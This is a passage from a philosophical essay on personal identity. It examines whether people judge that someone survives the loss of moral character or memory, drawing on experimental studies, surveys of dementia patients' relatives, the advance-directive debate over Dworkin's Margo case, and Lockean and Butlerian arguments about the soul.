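The most serious criticism of this research is that participants were not answering a question about survival. Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, argue that many of the experiments confuse personal identity with similarity. They imagine Bob, who is generous and kind to animals at twenty and later becomes a selfish man who robs shops and kicks dogs. Nobody thinks that Bob now needs a new passport or a new birthday, or that he no longer owes the tax he owed before. When people in an experiment deny that he is the same person, they mean that he has changed a great deal. Identical twins are different people even though they are very similar.

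The wording of the studies makes it plausible that participants were judging how much someone had changed, rather than whether he was numerically the same person. The slider in Study 2 ran from "the same person as before" to "completely different now", so its upper end described a difference in quality. Participants could also choose any percentage in between, but numerical identity doesn't come in percentages. Study 5 told people that they were meeting an old friend and asked about changes to "his" true self, which assumes that the friend still exists. Even "still Jim" is ambiguous, because we might say that a friend who has become tiresome is no longer the Jim we knew.

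De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018) reply in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity* by reversing the story. Suppose Bob is a cruel thief at twenty and later becomes kind. He changes as much as before, so if people were judging only similarity, they should give the same answer. Instead, they say that the improved Bob is still the same person but the corrupted Bob is no longer there. The psychologists also report that people's ratings of similarity do not explain their judgements of identity, whereas their belief in a good essence does. They conclude that people regard moral goodness as what defines a person, so that someone who loses it is no longer the same person.

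In their answer, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accept both the asymmetry and the explanation of it. If people think Bob was good underneath all along, they will think he changes less by becoming kind, because he comes to resemble what he already was. That explains why people give different answers to the two stories, even if no one thinks Bob has died in either. Starmans and Bloom add that people can think kindness is Bob's most important feature without thinking he would cease to exist if he lost it.

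They are right about this, and belief in a good essence is a poor basis for the opposite conclusion. People who hold that belief must think that Bob had hidden goodness when he was cruel at twenty. But if goodness can be hidden in a man who has always been cruel, it can also be hidden in a man who has become cruel, so they have no reason to think that such a man has lost his goodness or ceased to exist. Now suppose that Bob is kind at twenty, cruel at thirty and kind again at forty. If becoming cruel ends a person's existence and becoming kind does not, the man of forty is the same person as the man of thirty but not the man of twenty, even if he is exactly like the man of twenty. Yet most people would surely say that Bob was back to his old self.

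De Freitas and colleagues also object that the people who said Gage was "no longer Gage" meant it seriously and felt that the man they loved had gone. Relatives of people with dementia say similar things. De Freitas and colleagues argue that passports and birth dates belong only to a person's legal identity, which follows the body. Starmans and Bloom agree that severe dementia may be an exception, but they compare the remark about Gage with "I'm just not myself today", which nobody can mean literally. They also deny that legal identity simply follows the body. They argue that if Bob died and surgeons transplanted Fred's brain into his body, we would not go on calling the patient Bob or send him Bob's bills, but nobody proposes a new legal identity for a man who has only become wicked.

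Schwenkler and colleagues tested this directly by asking participants, after they had chosen between Art and Bart, how many people the story described apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. Among the 268 people in the final analysis, 92 per cent answered "one" when Phineas became cruel and 93 per cent when he became kind. Both groups also agreed strongly that the man after the accident had originally had the opposite character and that the accident had changed him. Similarly, in the same team's experiment with Jim, people who doubted that the patient was "still Jim" nonetheless counted one man.

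The 7 or 8 per cent who counted two people may have been careless or had their own theory, but they were about as common whichever way Phineas changed. If they had counted two because the first man's goodness had gone, they should have been more common among those who read that he became cruel. So the asymmetry found when people chose between Art and Bart disappeared when they had to count.

A question in Lithuanian can avoid the ambiguity because, when contrasted, *tas pats* means numerically the same and *toks pats* means the same in quality. Everett and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Berniūnas and Dranseika explained the difference to Lithuanian speakers and then asked about someone who had lost his memories. With the two senses separated, participants were more likely to agree that he was the same person. The early transplant studies may therefore have overestimated how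 much people think survival depends on memory, as well as morality.

### What people would owe to the patient

Everett and colleagues tried to answer Starmans and Bloom by asking about duties. You have obligations to your mother that you do not have to a stranger, and you still have them if she dyes her hair or changes her job, because she is still your mother. If people really believe that someone who loses her conscience is no longer the same person, they should think they owe her less. But Everett and colleagues argue that if people mean only that she is less similar to how she was before, their sense of duty should not change.

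In one experiment, 290 Americans thought of someone close to them and then imagined that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. In one version, both patients think and act just as before. In the others, both have lost either all their memories or their consciences. Participants said which patient, if either, was the person they knew. Then they learned that both patients would die without an injection, and that there was enough for only one.

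Most people thought that the person they knew had gone with the brain. But 40 per cent said that neither patient was that person when both had lost their consciences, compared with 32 per cent when both had lost their memories and 18 per cent when they had lost neither. When asked whom to save, 23 per cent said they would save neither patient if both had lost their consciences, compared with 5 per cent if both had lost their memories and 7 per cent if they had kept both conscience and memory.

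In a second experiment, 288 people decided whether to take one of the patients home and look after them until the patient died. This time, ratings of whether the patient was still the same person hardly differed between the three versions, and the researchers could not say why. But people still felt less obliged to care for a patient who had lost either memories or conscience. Sixteen per cent would take neither patient home when the patients' minds were unchanged, compared with 28 per cent after the loss of memory and 32 per cent after the loss of conscience.

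In the second experiment, people's sense of duty fell but their ratings of identity did not, which counts against using duty as a measure of identity. People might also want to abandon a patient without a conscience simply because of how he behaves. In the story, such patients show no emotion when the scientist threatens to torture the people they used to love. Someone could refuse to spend years nursing a man like that while being certain that he was her brother. We ordinarily think people can lose some of their claims on us by behaving badly enough, and we blame them for it because they are the same people.

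Everett and colleagues also doubt that we can separate similarity from identity at all. They suggest that some crimes have a time limit for prosecution partly because offenders become so unlike their earlier selves that they are no longer responsible for what they did. But they also say that such an offender would still be numerically the person who committed the crime. Parfit takes the same view of a Nobel Prize winner who injured a policeman in his youth. This view treats similarity as relevant to what someone deserves, and it makes sense only if we can distinguish similarity from identity.

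### Whether there are two of Ruth

People might also give conflicting answers because they have two kinds of survival in mind. The philosopher Ted Sider has suggested that people ordinarily have two concepts of a persisting person, each with its own intuitions, and that neither has priority over the other. Ruth might be using one concept when she says she would be gone without her memories, and the other when she fears the later woman's pain.

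Tierney goes further. On her Subscript View, there are usually at least two individuals where we thought there was one. A psychological self lasts as long as there is psychological continuity, and a biological self lasts as long as the organism is alive. Both are present when Ruth says "I", and she can mean either. They are related somewhat like a marble statue and the block it is made from, if those are two things in one place. If Ruth says that she was once a foetus, that is true of her biological self, while the claim that she could wake up in another body may be true of her psychological self.

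Some of Tierney's evidence comes from an experiment she and her colleagues published in 2014. They used Bartels and Urminsky's technique for changing how stable people think they are. One group read that people's defining characteristics change radically around the end of college, and another read that these characteristics are fixed by the end of adolescence. The first group thought they deserved less blame for cheating in a test a year earlier, but they were about as anxious as the second group about a future root canal. Tierney takes this to show that our judgements about responsibility depend on psychological links, and our fear of pain on something else, perhaps biological continuity.

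The experiment is better evidence for the distinction between kinds of concern than for two selves. Even if there is only one Ruth, she can think that she deserves less blame for something she did when she was very different, and that a root canal will hurt her however much she changes. The experiment's failure to find a difference in anxiety is also weak evidence that there is none, especially with dentistry, where there may be little room for anyone to become less afraid.

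The Subscript View also leaves the moral self effect unexplained if psychological continuity is meant in Parfit's sense. Nothing in Tobia's story suggests that Phineas has lost his memories, language or skills. He would be both psychologically and biologically continuous with the man before the accident, so both of his selves would survive. Tierney says that later research might lead us to replace these two relations with others, so she could add a moral self that ends when a kind man becomes cruel. But people who read about Phineas would then have had an additional individual to count, and nearly all of them counted only one.

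She could answer that people count loosely, as someone might count one thing on a plinth where a philosopher counts both a statue and a block. That is possible, but she would then need support for her view other than what people say when they count. The view also implies that two individuals think each of Ruth's thoughts, and that when Ruth resolves to take better care of herself, she might be promising to look after either of two selves. Sider's suggestion explains the conflicting judgements without positing two individuals, since one woman can have two concepts of herself.

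### Whether judgements can settle the question

Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory gives a reason to think that these experiments might tell us about identity itself. A philosopher might otherwise object that, even if psychologists removed every ambiguity, they would find out only what people believe about it. On Nozick's theory, Ruth will be whichever later being continues her most closely, provided that it is close enough. Closeness depends on how we weigh memories, character, body and so on. Nozick thought there was "not simply one correct measure of closeness for persons", and that each person's own weights help determine who she will be.

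Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, used this theory to study how much weight 1,525 people gave to different features of a person. Participants read about an accident that splits a person into two successors, one of whom might have the memories and the other the body. They divided compensation money between the successors or settled a dispute over an inheritance, and said which successor was the original person. Most based their judgments on memory, personality and other psychological features, and gave some weight to the body and to relationships.

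Many participants identified the original person with both successors, which cannot be right if the successors are two different people. Lewis's view that there were two people all along would make the judgement consistent, but probably few participants had this in mind. More likely, they thought that both successors had a fair claim to the money. A theory that made all such judgements true would be inconsistent, so philosophers need arguments for accepting some and rejecting others.

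Ruth's losses never produce a rival successor, so on Nozick's theory she survives if the later woman is close enough to her, and not otherwise. If closeness depends on how much weight Ruth herself gives to each of her features, the theory has the same problem as other theories on which survival depends on attitudes, because she may count as surviving by the weights she gives at forty but not by those she gives at fifty, or the reverse.

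Averaging many people's answers would avoid that problem, but we would first have to decide which question to use. On average, people narrowly judge that a man who has lost his conscience is not "still Jim", but when they are asked how many men there are, their answers clearly imply that he survives. The counting question is better for this purpose because it is harder to mistake for a question about similarity.

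An overwhelming majority can also be wrong about how many things there are. Nearly everyone once took the morning star and the evening star for two heavenly bodies, but both are the planet Venus. In the same way, if Ruth is an organism or a brain, she will last as long as that organism or brain does, whatever her neighbours say. Their judgements help to fix what the word "person" refers to, and a theory on which nobody survived an ordinary day would not be about persons. But once we know roughly what the word refers to, we have to study that thing to learn what it can survive.

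Some philosophers think that our shared practices decide when one person ends and another begins, as they do for nations but not for planets. If they are right, surveys could come close to settling the question. But the surveys so far do not support the view that Ruth, the retired midwife, would cease to exist if she lost her values. Nearly everyone says that Phineas is still the same person, even when his kindness has turned into a love of hurting people, which is a far worse change than Ruth's loss of faith.

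## Dementia: what families and patients lose

The patients in these experiments were invented, but some relatives of real people with dementia do say that the person they knew has gone. What a patient loses depends on the disease.

Frontotemporal dementia damages the front and sides of the brain, often in middle age. Its behavioural form changes how people treat others. Ruth might stop caring whether her daughter was upset, or make crude remarks at a funeral yet still remember the funeral clearly. The systematic review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* reports that patients with this form often judge accidental harm to be intentional and attempted harm to be permissible.

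Alzheimer's disease usually affects memory first. Ruth would repeat questions and get lost on the way home, and later struggle with words and reasoning, but her kindness might last for years. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Ruth would gradually lose the ability to walk, speak and swallow, but might keep everything on her list. Some ALS patients also have mental symptoms, and *Unraveling Moral Reasoning in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* suggests that trouble recognising emotions may affect their moral judgements.

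### A survey of relatives

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) used these differences to test their claim about morality on real patients. Through online support groups they found 248 volunteers, of whom 76 had a relative with frontotemporal dementia, 114 with Alzheimer's and 58 with ALS. About three-quarters were describing a husband, wife or partner, and most saw the patient every day. They answered four questions about the patient's identity and one about daily life. The average answers were:

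| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1–5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep are the changes? (0–100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1–4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How much has the illness impaired daily functioning? (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

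Strohminger and Nichols combined answers to the four identity questions into one score and compared the groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. The gap between frontotemporal dementia and ALS was very large, at 1.54 standard deviations. The gap was 1.05 between Alzheimer's and ALS, and 0.45 between frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's. The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so severity doesn't explain the differences.

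The relatives also rated the patients' symptoms and how much the patients had changed in moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and in other traits, such as humour and curiosity. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each kind of change was related to the identity score when the others stayed the same. Patients whose moral change was one standard deviation greater scored about 0.73 standard deviations higher on identity change. The corresponding figure for loss of language was 0.15. Memory loss, depression, movement problems and changes in other traits had no detectable effect. Moral change was also the only significant predictor in separate analyses of frontotemporal dementia (0.80) and Alzheimer's (between 0.5 and 0.6).

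Relatives were most likely to feel that a patient had become someone else when he had become dishonest, disloyal or cold. The finding about memory is less secure. Among the Alzheimer's patients, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, about half that for moral change. With only 114 patients, the researchers could not rule out that this association was due to chance, but that is not evidence that memory makes no difference. The model that combined all three diseases also used a single rating for memory loss but combined fifteen for moral change, and a cruder measure tends to make a factor look less important than it is.

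A survey taken at one time also can't show what caused what. A wife may rate her husband as less loyal and grateful because she feels he has become a stranger. Strohminger and Nichols found that perceived identity change accounted for the link between moral change and a worsening relationship. When they tried a model in which the worsening relationship came first, the links were weaker. That makes their preferred order more plausible but doesn't establish it. In addition, people who join support groups may be having a harder time than other relatives.

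None of the questions asked whether the patient still existed. A woman who literally believed her husband was gone should have answered 1 when asked whether he was the same person underneath. Even for frontotemporal dementia, the average was 2.99, almost exactly the middle of the scale.

In *Withering Minds*, Lyreskog (2021) quotes the philosopher A. H. Lesser's suggestion that relatives don't mean such remarks literally. Lesser says that if relatives really thought someone they loved had left and another person had taken her place, they should be less distressed than if they thought she was still there but couldn't recognise them. Lyreskog replies that carers grieve more in the months and years before the patient's death than in the months after it. But people also grieve when a marriage ends and both partners are alive, so carers could grieve this way whether they believe the patient has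 gone or is still there.

### What patients report

Patients may notice much less change than their relatives do. In *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, fifteen people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia rated changes in their own behaviour, and relatives rated the same changes. The median score for loss of inhibition was 0 from patients and 19 from relatives. For apathy, the scores were 1 and 38. Lack of insight is a common symptom of the disease, so the patients' answers are poor evidence that little has changed.

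In *Who am I?*, El Haj, Kapogiannis and Boutoleau-Bretonnière (2022) had patients with the same condition complete sentences beginning "I am", without asking about change. The patients produced fewer sentences than healthy people did, but with a similar balance of physical, social and psychological descriptions. They may have had a less detailed idea of themselves, or just less to say about anything.

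People in the early stages of other dementias can often say more. Regier and Cotter (2023), in *Self-reported components of self-identity in persons living with early-stage dementia*, held discussions with twenty of them, who described themselves in terms of their work, family role, personal characteristics, hobbies, religion and social networks. Ruth might say that she is a midwife, a mother and a Catholic. Dementia had lowered the self-esteem of the twelve women in Scott's *The changing self* (2021) and left them sad and angry, and they changed how they behaved to cope. Feeling diminished is different from feeling that one has been replaced, though *The meaning of "total pain" in the context of living and dying* mentions research in which some patients said they felt like "a different person".

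These studies are small and can seldom include people with advanced dementia, whom families are most likely to describe as gone. Hutmacher (2020), in *Understanding the self of people with dementia*, argues that such patients lose much of the self that remembers and tells a life story, but that the self that experiences things stays relatively intact. Fuchs (2020), in *Embodiment and personal identity in dementia*, adds that familiar habits and preferences persist in the body. Ruth might still support a baby's head correctly when she could no longer say what her job had been.

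### Margo's contentment

In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman with Alzheimer's whom he called Margo. She enjoyed mystery novels, although her place in the book jumped about from day to day, and she painted the same picture over and over. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to suppose that, before her illness, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

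Dworkin thought that Margo's earlier wishes should prevail, partly because of autonomy, the right to make decisions about one's own life. In his view, we respect people's choices so that they can shape their lives by their own convictions. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, rejects the idea that we do so because people know best what is good for them, since we also let them do things they know are bad for them, such as smoking. Margo can no longer shape her life by her convictions, so her present wishes lack that kind of authority. But she could when she signed the document, and how her life ended was one of the things she wanted to shape.

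Dworkin compares two Jehovah's Witnesses who have refused blood transfusions in writing. Each has an accident and begs for blood. The first is in his right mind, so he has changed his decision and doctors should give him the transfusion. The accident has deranged the second, and if doctors give him blood, he will be appalled when he recovers. Dworkin thinks doctors would violate the second man's autonomy by treating him. He adds that regret alone can't explain the difference, because we should treat the first man even if we were sure he would regret it tomorrow.

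This shows that future regret isn't enough to make the earlier decision binding. It doesn't show that incapacity is enough when there is no prospect of regret, as in Margo's case, since she will never recover. Dworkin accepted that his view had "austere consequences", since it implies that a patient's right to autonomy can require doctors to refuse her pleas for her life. He allowed that we might be unable to refuse her, or have other good reasons not to, but insisted that granting her plea would violate her autonomy.

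Dworkin's other argument is about what is good for Margo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that he distinguished experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in having enjoyable experiences. If Ruth loved playing with dolls as a child but wouldn't enjoy it now, giving her a doll does her no good. Critical interests are interests in the success of what a person values, whether or not she experiences it. If a sailor cared about his wooden boat, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he dies. Margo's wish not to end her life with dementia was a critical interest. Dworkin thought it was still hers, and more important than her pleasure in painting, even though she no longer understood it.

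Both arguments assume that the patient is numerically the same person as the woman who signed. Dworkin believed she was, but said he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if she wasn't. If a son says "My mother has gone, and she would never have wanted this" and means the first part literally, then his mother's wishes would concern somebody else's treatment. Wagner (2022), in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, points out that if the patient were someone else, it would also seem pointless to ask relatives what she would have wanted.

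Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggested a way round this. They thought that if a person ceases to exist and leaves behind a being who is not a person, she has something like a property right over that being, much as she has over her corpse. But a conscious patient, unlike a corpse, can enjoy things such as a mystery novel, and it is hard to see how anyone could own such a patient in the same way.

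### Whose interests count now

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. If Margo no longer cares about avoiding dementia, her doctors can't go back and satisfy the woman who did. Dresser also doubted that a patient whose psychology had changed so drastically was the same person. In a later reply, *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that doctors should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

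The sailor's boat is a good answer to the objection about time, since people can sometimes satisfy a past interest now. But preserving the boat doesn't require anyone to die. Even if Margo's old wish still counts, her doctors could fulfil it only by letting her die of a curable illness and lose a life she enjoys. Dresser can make this point without claiming that Margo is a new person.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska argues that patients like Margo may still have the capacities Dworkin thought important. In her view, he confused the ability to value things with the ability to work out how to act on those values. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still value things. Ruth might be upset to see another resident crying and believe she ought to help, even though she can't remember where the tissues are. A carer can fetch them for her. If Ruth used to value independence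 above everything and now values being with her daughter, Jaworska thinks her present values should guide her care.

Her argument depends on what a patient is like. Frankfurt distinguishes between wanting something and caring about it. Someone who paints every morning may care about painting, or may only want to do it when she sees the brushes. Firlik's description doesn't settle which was true of Margo. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin sets a lower standard. She thinks the ability to make choices and control one's own experiences deserves protection even if the choices don't express values. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, holds that Margo still has authentic preferences, and that in simple cases they should override the document.

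McMahan, like Dworkin, sides with the earlier person, but for a different reason. He imagines a woman devoted to creative intellectual work who leaves instructions like Margo's. On his view, the later patient is the same individual, but her psychological links with the earlier woman are so weak that their interests are almost as separate as those of two people. He still favors the earlier woman's interests because she was rational and autonomous and her part of the life was longer and more unified. He also doubts that the patient has a strong interest in living on. Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, thinks this is inconsistent, because links too weak to give the woman much reason to care about the patient should also give her less authority over what happens to the patient.

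Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, replies to McMahan that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, while the patient's survival is at stake now. That is the better way to weigh the two interests in the case of Margo's pneumonia, because the antibiotics are easy to take and she is happy. The case would be different if the treatment were painful and she could not understand why people were hurting her, or if she were already miserable.

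A patient's earlier values can guide her care without being enough to justify ending her life. If Ruth had asked her children to take her to Mass every Sunday, they would have good reason to do so as long as she didn't mind. If the organ began to frighten her, they should take her home.

### The same self, coming apart

These arguments tend to set an earlier self against a later one. Japa Pallikkathayil, building on Korsgaard's account of practical identity, proposes that dementia fragments the existing self rather than creating a new one. Ruth may comfort a neighbour just as a midwife would, and an hour later insist that her mother is expecting her at the farm. Both are recognisably parts of Ruth's life, but she can no longer fit them together well enough to plan a day. On this view, carers are not choosing between the earlier Ruth and a second person with plans of her own.

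*Dementia* reports that when somebody told one patient to be at peace, she answered that she was not at peace but "in pieces".

If Pallikkathayil is right, carers are helping one woman, and her earlier values may help them understand what she does now. The proposal fits Ruth's confusion better than it fits frontotemporal dementia, in which a patient may become fairly consistently selfish. It also doesn't fit Margo very well, since she seems content rather than torn. Because it is mainly an account of agency, we need other grounds for thinking that the fragments belong to one surviving person, and the patient's living brain and body provide them.

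### A recovery without a past

Lyreskog finds McMahan's Embodied Mind Account the most convincing of the leading theories of identity. But the account implies that a woman who has just been diagnosed with dementia has less reason to care about herself as a patient than about herself in good health. Lyreskog objects that this is odd, since she is the same person in both cases.

He also imagines a man called Fenix, who at sixty-five has such advanced Alzheimer's that he is barely conscious. Over three years, an experimental treatment grows new brain tissue and restores his mental abilities to those of other men his age, but his memories, values, interests and relationships are gone for good. McMahan would say that Fenix has survived, because his brain never stopped supporting consciousness, but that he had little reason beforehand to care about the man he would become. Lyreskog thinks that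 Fenix has not survived, and that Fenix should have dreaded this man taking his place in his family.

Lyreskog therefore adds a condition to McMahan's account. To survive, a person must also keep personality, values and relationships "of a higher order", roughly those that are truly her own, but she need not keep her memories. The condition makes part of the core essential again, so it faces the same difficulty as before. If Fenix learned at sixty-five that the treatment would leave the recovered man in agony, he would surely be afraid for himself.

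One of Lyreskog's arguments also counts against the new condition. He rejects the theory that identity depends on being able to tell one's life story, partly because some patients who lose this ability become lucid again shortly before they die, and it would be strange if they had stopped existing in between. A patient's affection for her family can also seem to vanish and come back. Lyreskog could say that the affection was there all along, but then her family could not tell from her behaviour whether she still existed.

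He says only that it is "more correct" to deny that the barely conscious patient is Fenix than to affirm it, and that no new person has taken his place. That leaves it unclear who the patient is. The example does show how little survival might give a family, since Fenix's wife would have a healthy husband who, as far as he knew, had never met her.

### The harm in calling someone lost

Christine Bryden, who has dementia and campaigns for others with it, says her diagnosis gave her an "overwhelming fear of future non-being". She blames the widespread belief that dementia destroys the person. Carter (2024), in *The Person as Environmentally Integrated*, calls this belief the loss narrative and argues that it contributes to stigma and oppression. In a 2011 survey in Northern Ireland, 75 per cent agreed that once people have dementia, "the person you knew eventually disappears". In a British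 study published the same year, most people with early-stage dementia said that their identity as a whole had changed little, even though their personalities had changed.

Carter thinks the belief distorts how people see patients. They notice what a patient loses and not what she might gain, such as the keener enjoyment of the present that Bryden describes. They treat the woman she was before the illness as the authentic one, so if she becomes happier, they put it down to the disease. And they assume little can improve her life. Between 2011 and 2016, more than 95 per cent of the dementia research funding from the G7 countries went to cures and treatments that might change the course of the disease. Carter doesn't object to looking for a cure, but points out that it is unlikely to come in time for most people who have dementia today.

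A harmful belief can still be true, and Carter leaves open whether a patient is numerically the same person as before. But the harm is a good reason not to tell a newly diagnosed woman that she will disappear without strong evidence, and the survey of relatives provides none. What people say in front of patients matters too. A woman with dementia interviewed for *Experiences of primary care for people with dementia from socioeconomically disadvantaged areas* remembered a doctor who turned her chair to face her and let her answer for herself, which she said made her "feel more of a person".

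Relatives shouldn't have to pretend they have lost nothing. If frontotemporal dementia has made a woman's father cruel, it would be unkind to tell her he has merely changed. She can say she has lost the father who used to ring her every Sunday, and still ask the nurse why nobody has treated his toothache.

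## What the loss of the core implies for the idea of a soul

A priest who visits that father might tell his daughter that the disease has damaged his brain but not his soul. Many families would find this comforting, but it creates a difficulty for anyone who also thinks that a person cannot survive the loss of her core. Ruth might believe all of these:

1. She exists for as long as her soul does.
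2. Her soul could exist without her faith, her cherished memories and her love for her children.
3. She could not exist without them.

The three claims can't all be true, because the first two imply that Ruth would survive the loss and the third denies it. Her Church would have her reject the third, because it teaches that her soul is immortal whatever she comes to believe. If she lost her faith, she would still exist and might have to answer to God for losing it. Locke rejected the first. Someone who rejects the second has to explain what sort of thing a soul is if it can't exist without the things Ruth cares about.

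### Three meanings of "soul"

Plato's *Phaedo* describes the soul as a simple, unchanging thing that can outlast the body. Many later philosophers have thought of it as an immaterial substance that thinks a person's thoughts and could in principle leave the body.

Aristotle used the word "soul" differently, to mean the form of a living body, which is the organisation that makes some matter a living thing with the powers of its kind. He compared it to an eye's power of sight, which is not an extra part of the eye. Berger (2016), in *A dilemma for the soul theory of personal identity*, distinguishes a version of this view on which the soul needs a body from one, associated with Aquinas, on which it can exist without a body. If Ruth lost her faith, her body would still be organised as a living human body, so she would still have a soul in Aristotle's sense. His view therefore gives much the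 same answers as animalism. Aquinas's version has to explain how the organisation of a body can outlast the body, and a soul that can do that seems similar to an immaterial substance.

People also use "soul" for the deepest part of someone's character, as when they say that a politician has sold his soul. Strohminger's *Identity Is Essentially Moral* mentions an episode of *The Simpsons* in which Bart sells his soul for five dollars. Automatic doors stop opening for him, jokes no longer make him laugh, and pets shrink from his touch. Sacks was perhaps using the word partly in this sense when he wondered whether illness had "de-souled" Jimmie. Parfit's Russian may have lost his soul in this sense when he decided to keep his land. But Bart still exists to regret the sale, as does the Russian to enjoy his estates, so losing one's soul in this sense is a terrible thing that happens to a person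 who still exists.

### The soul of Nestor

Locke thought it more probable than not that a person's consciousness belongs to a single immaterial substance, but he denied that this substance makes her the same person over time. He once met a man who was convinced that he had the soul of Socrates. The man was conscious of nothing that Socrates had thought or done, and Locke asked whether anyone would call him the same person as Socrates.

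Locke then asks the reader to imagine having a soul that was once at the siege of Troy, in the body of Nestor or Thersites. In Homer, Nestor is a wise old king and Thersites a foul-mouthed soldier. The reader remembers nothing of either life. Locke's argument goes roughly like this:

1. The soul that was in Nestor could now be in you without any consciousness of what Nestor did.
2. If so, you could not think of Nestor's actions as your own, or be concerned in them more than in anyone else's.
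3. So you would not be the same person as Nestor.
4. So having the same soul is not enough to make someone the same person.

Locke compares the soul to matter. Having particles in your body that were once part of Nestor's doesn't make you Nestor, and he thinks having Nestor's soul wouldn't either. Only being conscious of something Nestor did would make you the same person as Nestor.

Locke also doubted that a person needs to keep the same soul, since if her consciousness passed to another soul, she would go with it. Reid objected that "two or twenty intelligent beings" could then be one person, and that one intelligent being could be twenty persons if it lost its memory often enough. Locke would have accepted something like this. He imagined two consciousnesses alternating in one body, one by day and the other by night, and thought they would be two persons even if they shared an immaterial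 spirit.

Someone who believes that she is her soul should reject the step from 2 to 3. Ruth may feel no concern about something she did at four and has completely forgotten, but she still did it. Nestor's life is also over, and people are easily indifferent to the past. Suppose instead that an angel tells Ruth that her soul will one day enter a newborn girl, who will remember nothing of Ruth and will be badly burned when she is six. In Ruth's place, some people would dread the burn as their own, and others would only pity the girl. Their reaction would probably depend on whether they already believed that they go wherever their souls go. So Locke's example will persuade people who share his view but gives others little reason to change their minds.

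Locke's argument about justice is stronger. Suppose God punishes a man in this life for what he did in an earlier one, and the man can never be conscious of having done it. Locke asks, "what difference is there between that punishment and being created miserable?" If the man can never connect his suffering with a crime, it is hard to see what having the criminal's soul adds. But Locke's question is about what we can fairly hold someone responsible for, and, as with Leibniz's king of China, the answer doesn't settle who exists.

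### An empty soul or a copied one

Suppose Ruth has an immaterial soul. Either it could lose every belief, value and memory and still be the same soul, or it could not.

If Ruth's soul could survive without her memories, convictions and loves, its survival would not guarantee any of the things she was afraid of losing. When she said at forty that she would have died without her faith, she was not worried about whether an immaterial substance would last. She could also keep those things without keeping her soul. Suppose that last night God replaced her soul with another and gave the new one all her memories, convictions and loves. Neither her children nor the mother they met at breakfast could ever tell that anything had changed, but if Ruth is her soul, she would no longer exist.

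If Ruth's soul could not lose its contents and remain the same soul, then it is at least partly made up of a psychology and has the same problems as any other psychology. Its contents change by degrees, as her links with her earlier self do, and we cannot tell from its being immaterial whether a soul with a fifth of its old contents is still the same soul.

Berger also imagines a soul that splits into two souls with the same psychology, which raises the same puzzle as dividing Ruth's brain between two bodies. Believers in souls could borrow David Lewis's reply that there were two all along, or Parfit's that what matters does not require identity. Berger thinks they would then lose their main reason for invoking souls, which was to give a strict answer to questions about who is who. He points out that believers who insist souls cannot split would need to know what makes a soul the same soul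 before they could say that splitting would destroy it.

Berger argues that if souls change, we need to know what makes a soul the same one after it changes, and if they don't, we need to know why an unchanging soul stays with a body that keeps changing. He considers the answer that God keeps it there. If God does so because the woman is still Ruth, something other than her soul makes her Ruth. If she is Ruth only because God keeps that soul in her body, Berger thinks God's choice is arbitrary.

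This objection to unchanging souls seems weaker than the objection that they preserve nothing Ruth cares about. The reason a lodger stays at one address for thirty years isn't what makes him the same lodger. Likewise, if Ruth is her soul, the question of why it stays in her body is about where she is, and someone could be unable to answer it and still be right about what makes her Ruth.

### Sameness without degrees

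Reid and Butler would say that Ruth survives even if her soul loses all its contents, so this loss is no objection to the idea of a soul. *Thomas Reid on personal identity* (Speaks, 2006) quotes Reid as saying that he is not thought, action or feeling, but "something that thinks, and acts, and suffers". Reid adds that a man who loses his estate, his health and his strength "has lost nothing of his personality". In the same way, Ruth's faith would be something she has, and losing it would leave her worse off but would not take away any part of her.

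Reid thought that a person could not have parts. He argued that if a man's leg were part of the person, then after an amputation the leg would be entitled to some of his property and liable for some of his debts. This is a bad argument, because a company's filing cabinets are part of the company even though they owe no share of its debts. Reid had a stronger case when he said that a person's identity "admits of no degrees".

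Butler distinguished two senses of "same". When a man swears that a tree is the same one that stood there fifty years ago, he means that it is the same for the purposes of property and ordinary life. The tree may not have a single particle in common with the earlier one, so Butler thought that it was the same only in a "loose and popular" sense. He held that persons are the same in a strict sense, which requires the same substance. He argued for this as follows:

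1. The person who remembers doing something is either a substance or a property of a substance.
2. If she is a substance, then to be the same person is to be the same substance.
3. If she is a property, the substance must still be the same, because a property cannot pass from one substance to another.
4. So, either way, the same person requires the same substance.

An animalist can accept this conclusion if she counts a living organism as a substance. Butler would object that organisms, like trees, remain the same only in a loose sense, because their matter is always being replaced. But his objection assumes that a thing can't strictly remain the same once all its matter has been replaced, which an animalist denies.

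Butler also made a practical argument. If today's Ruth and tomorrow's Ruth were only similar people, today's Ruth would have no more interest in tomorrow's than in anyone else, but no sane person neglects her health for this reason. Parfit thinks psychological links could justify Ruth's concern for her future self even without identity. If Butler is right that they couldn't, it follows only that Ruth will exist tomorrow, which she could do as an organism, without a soul.

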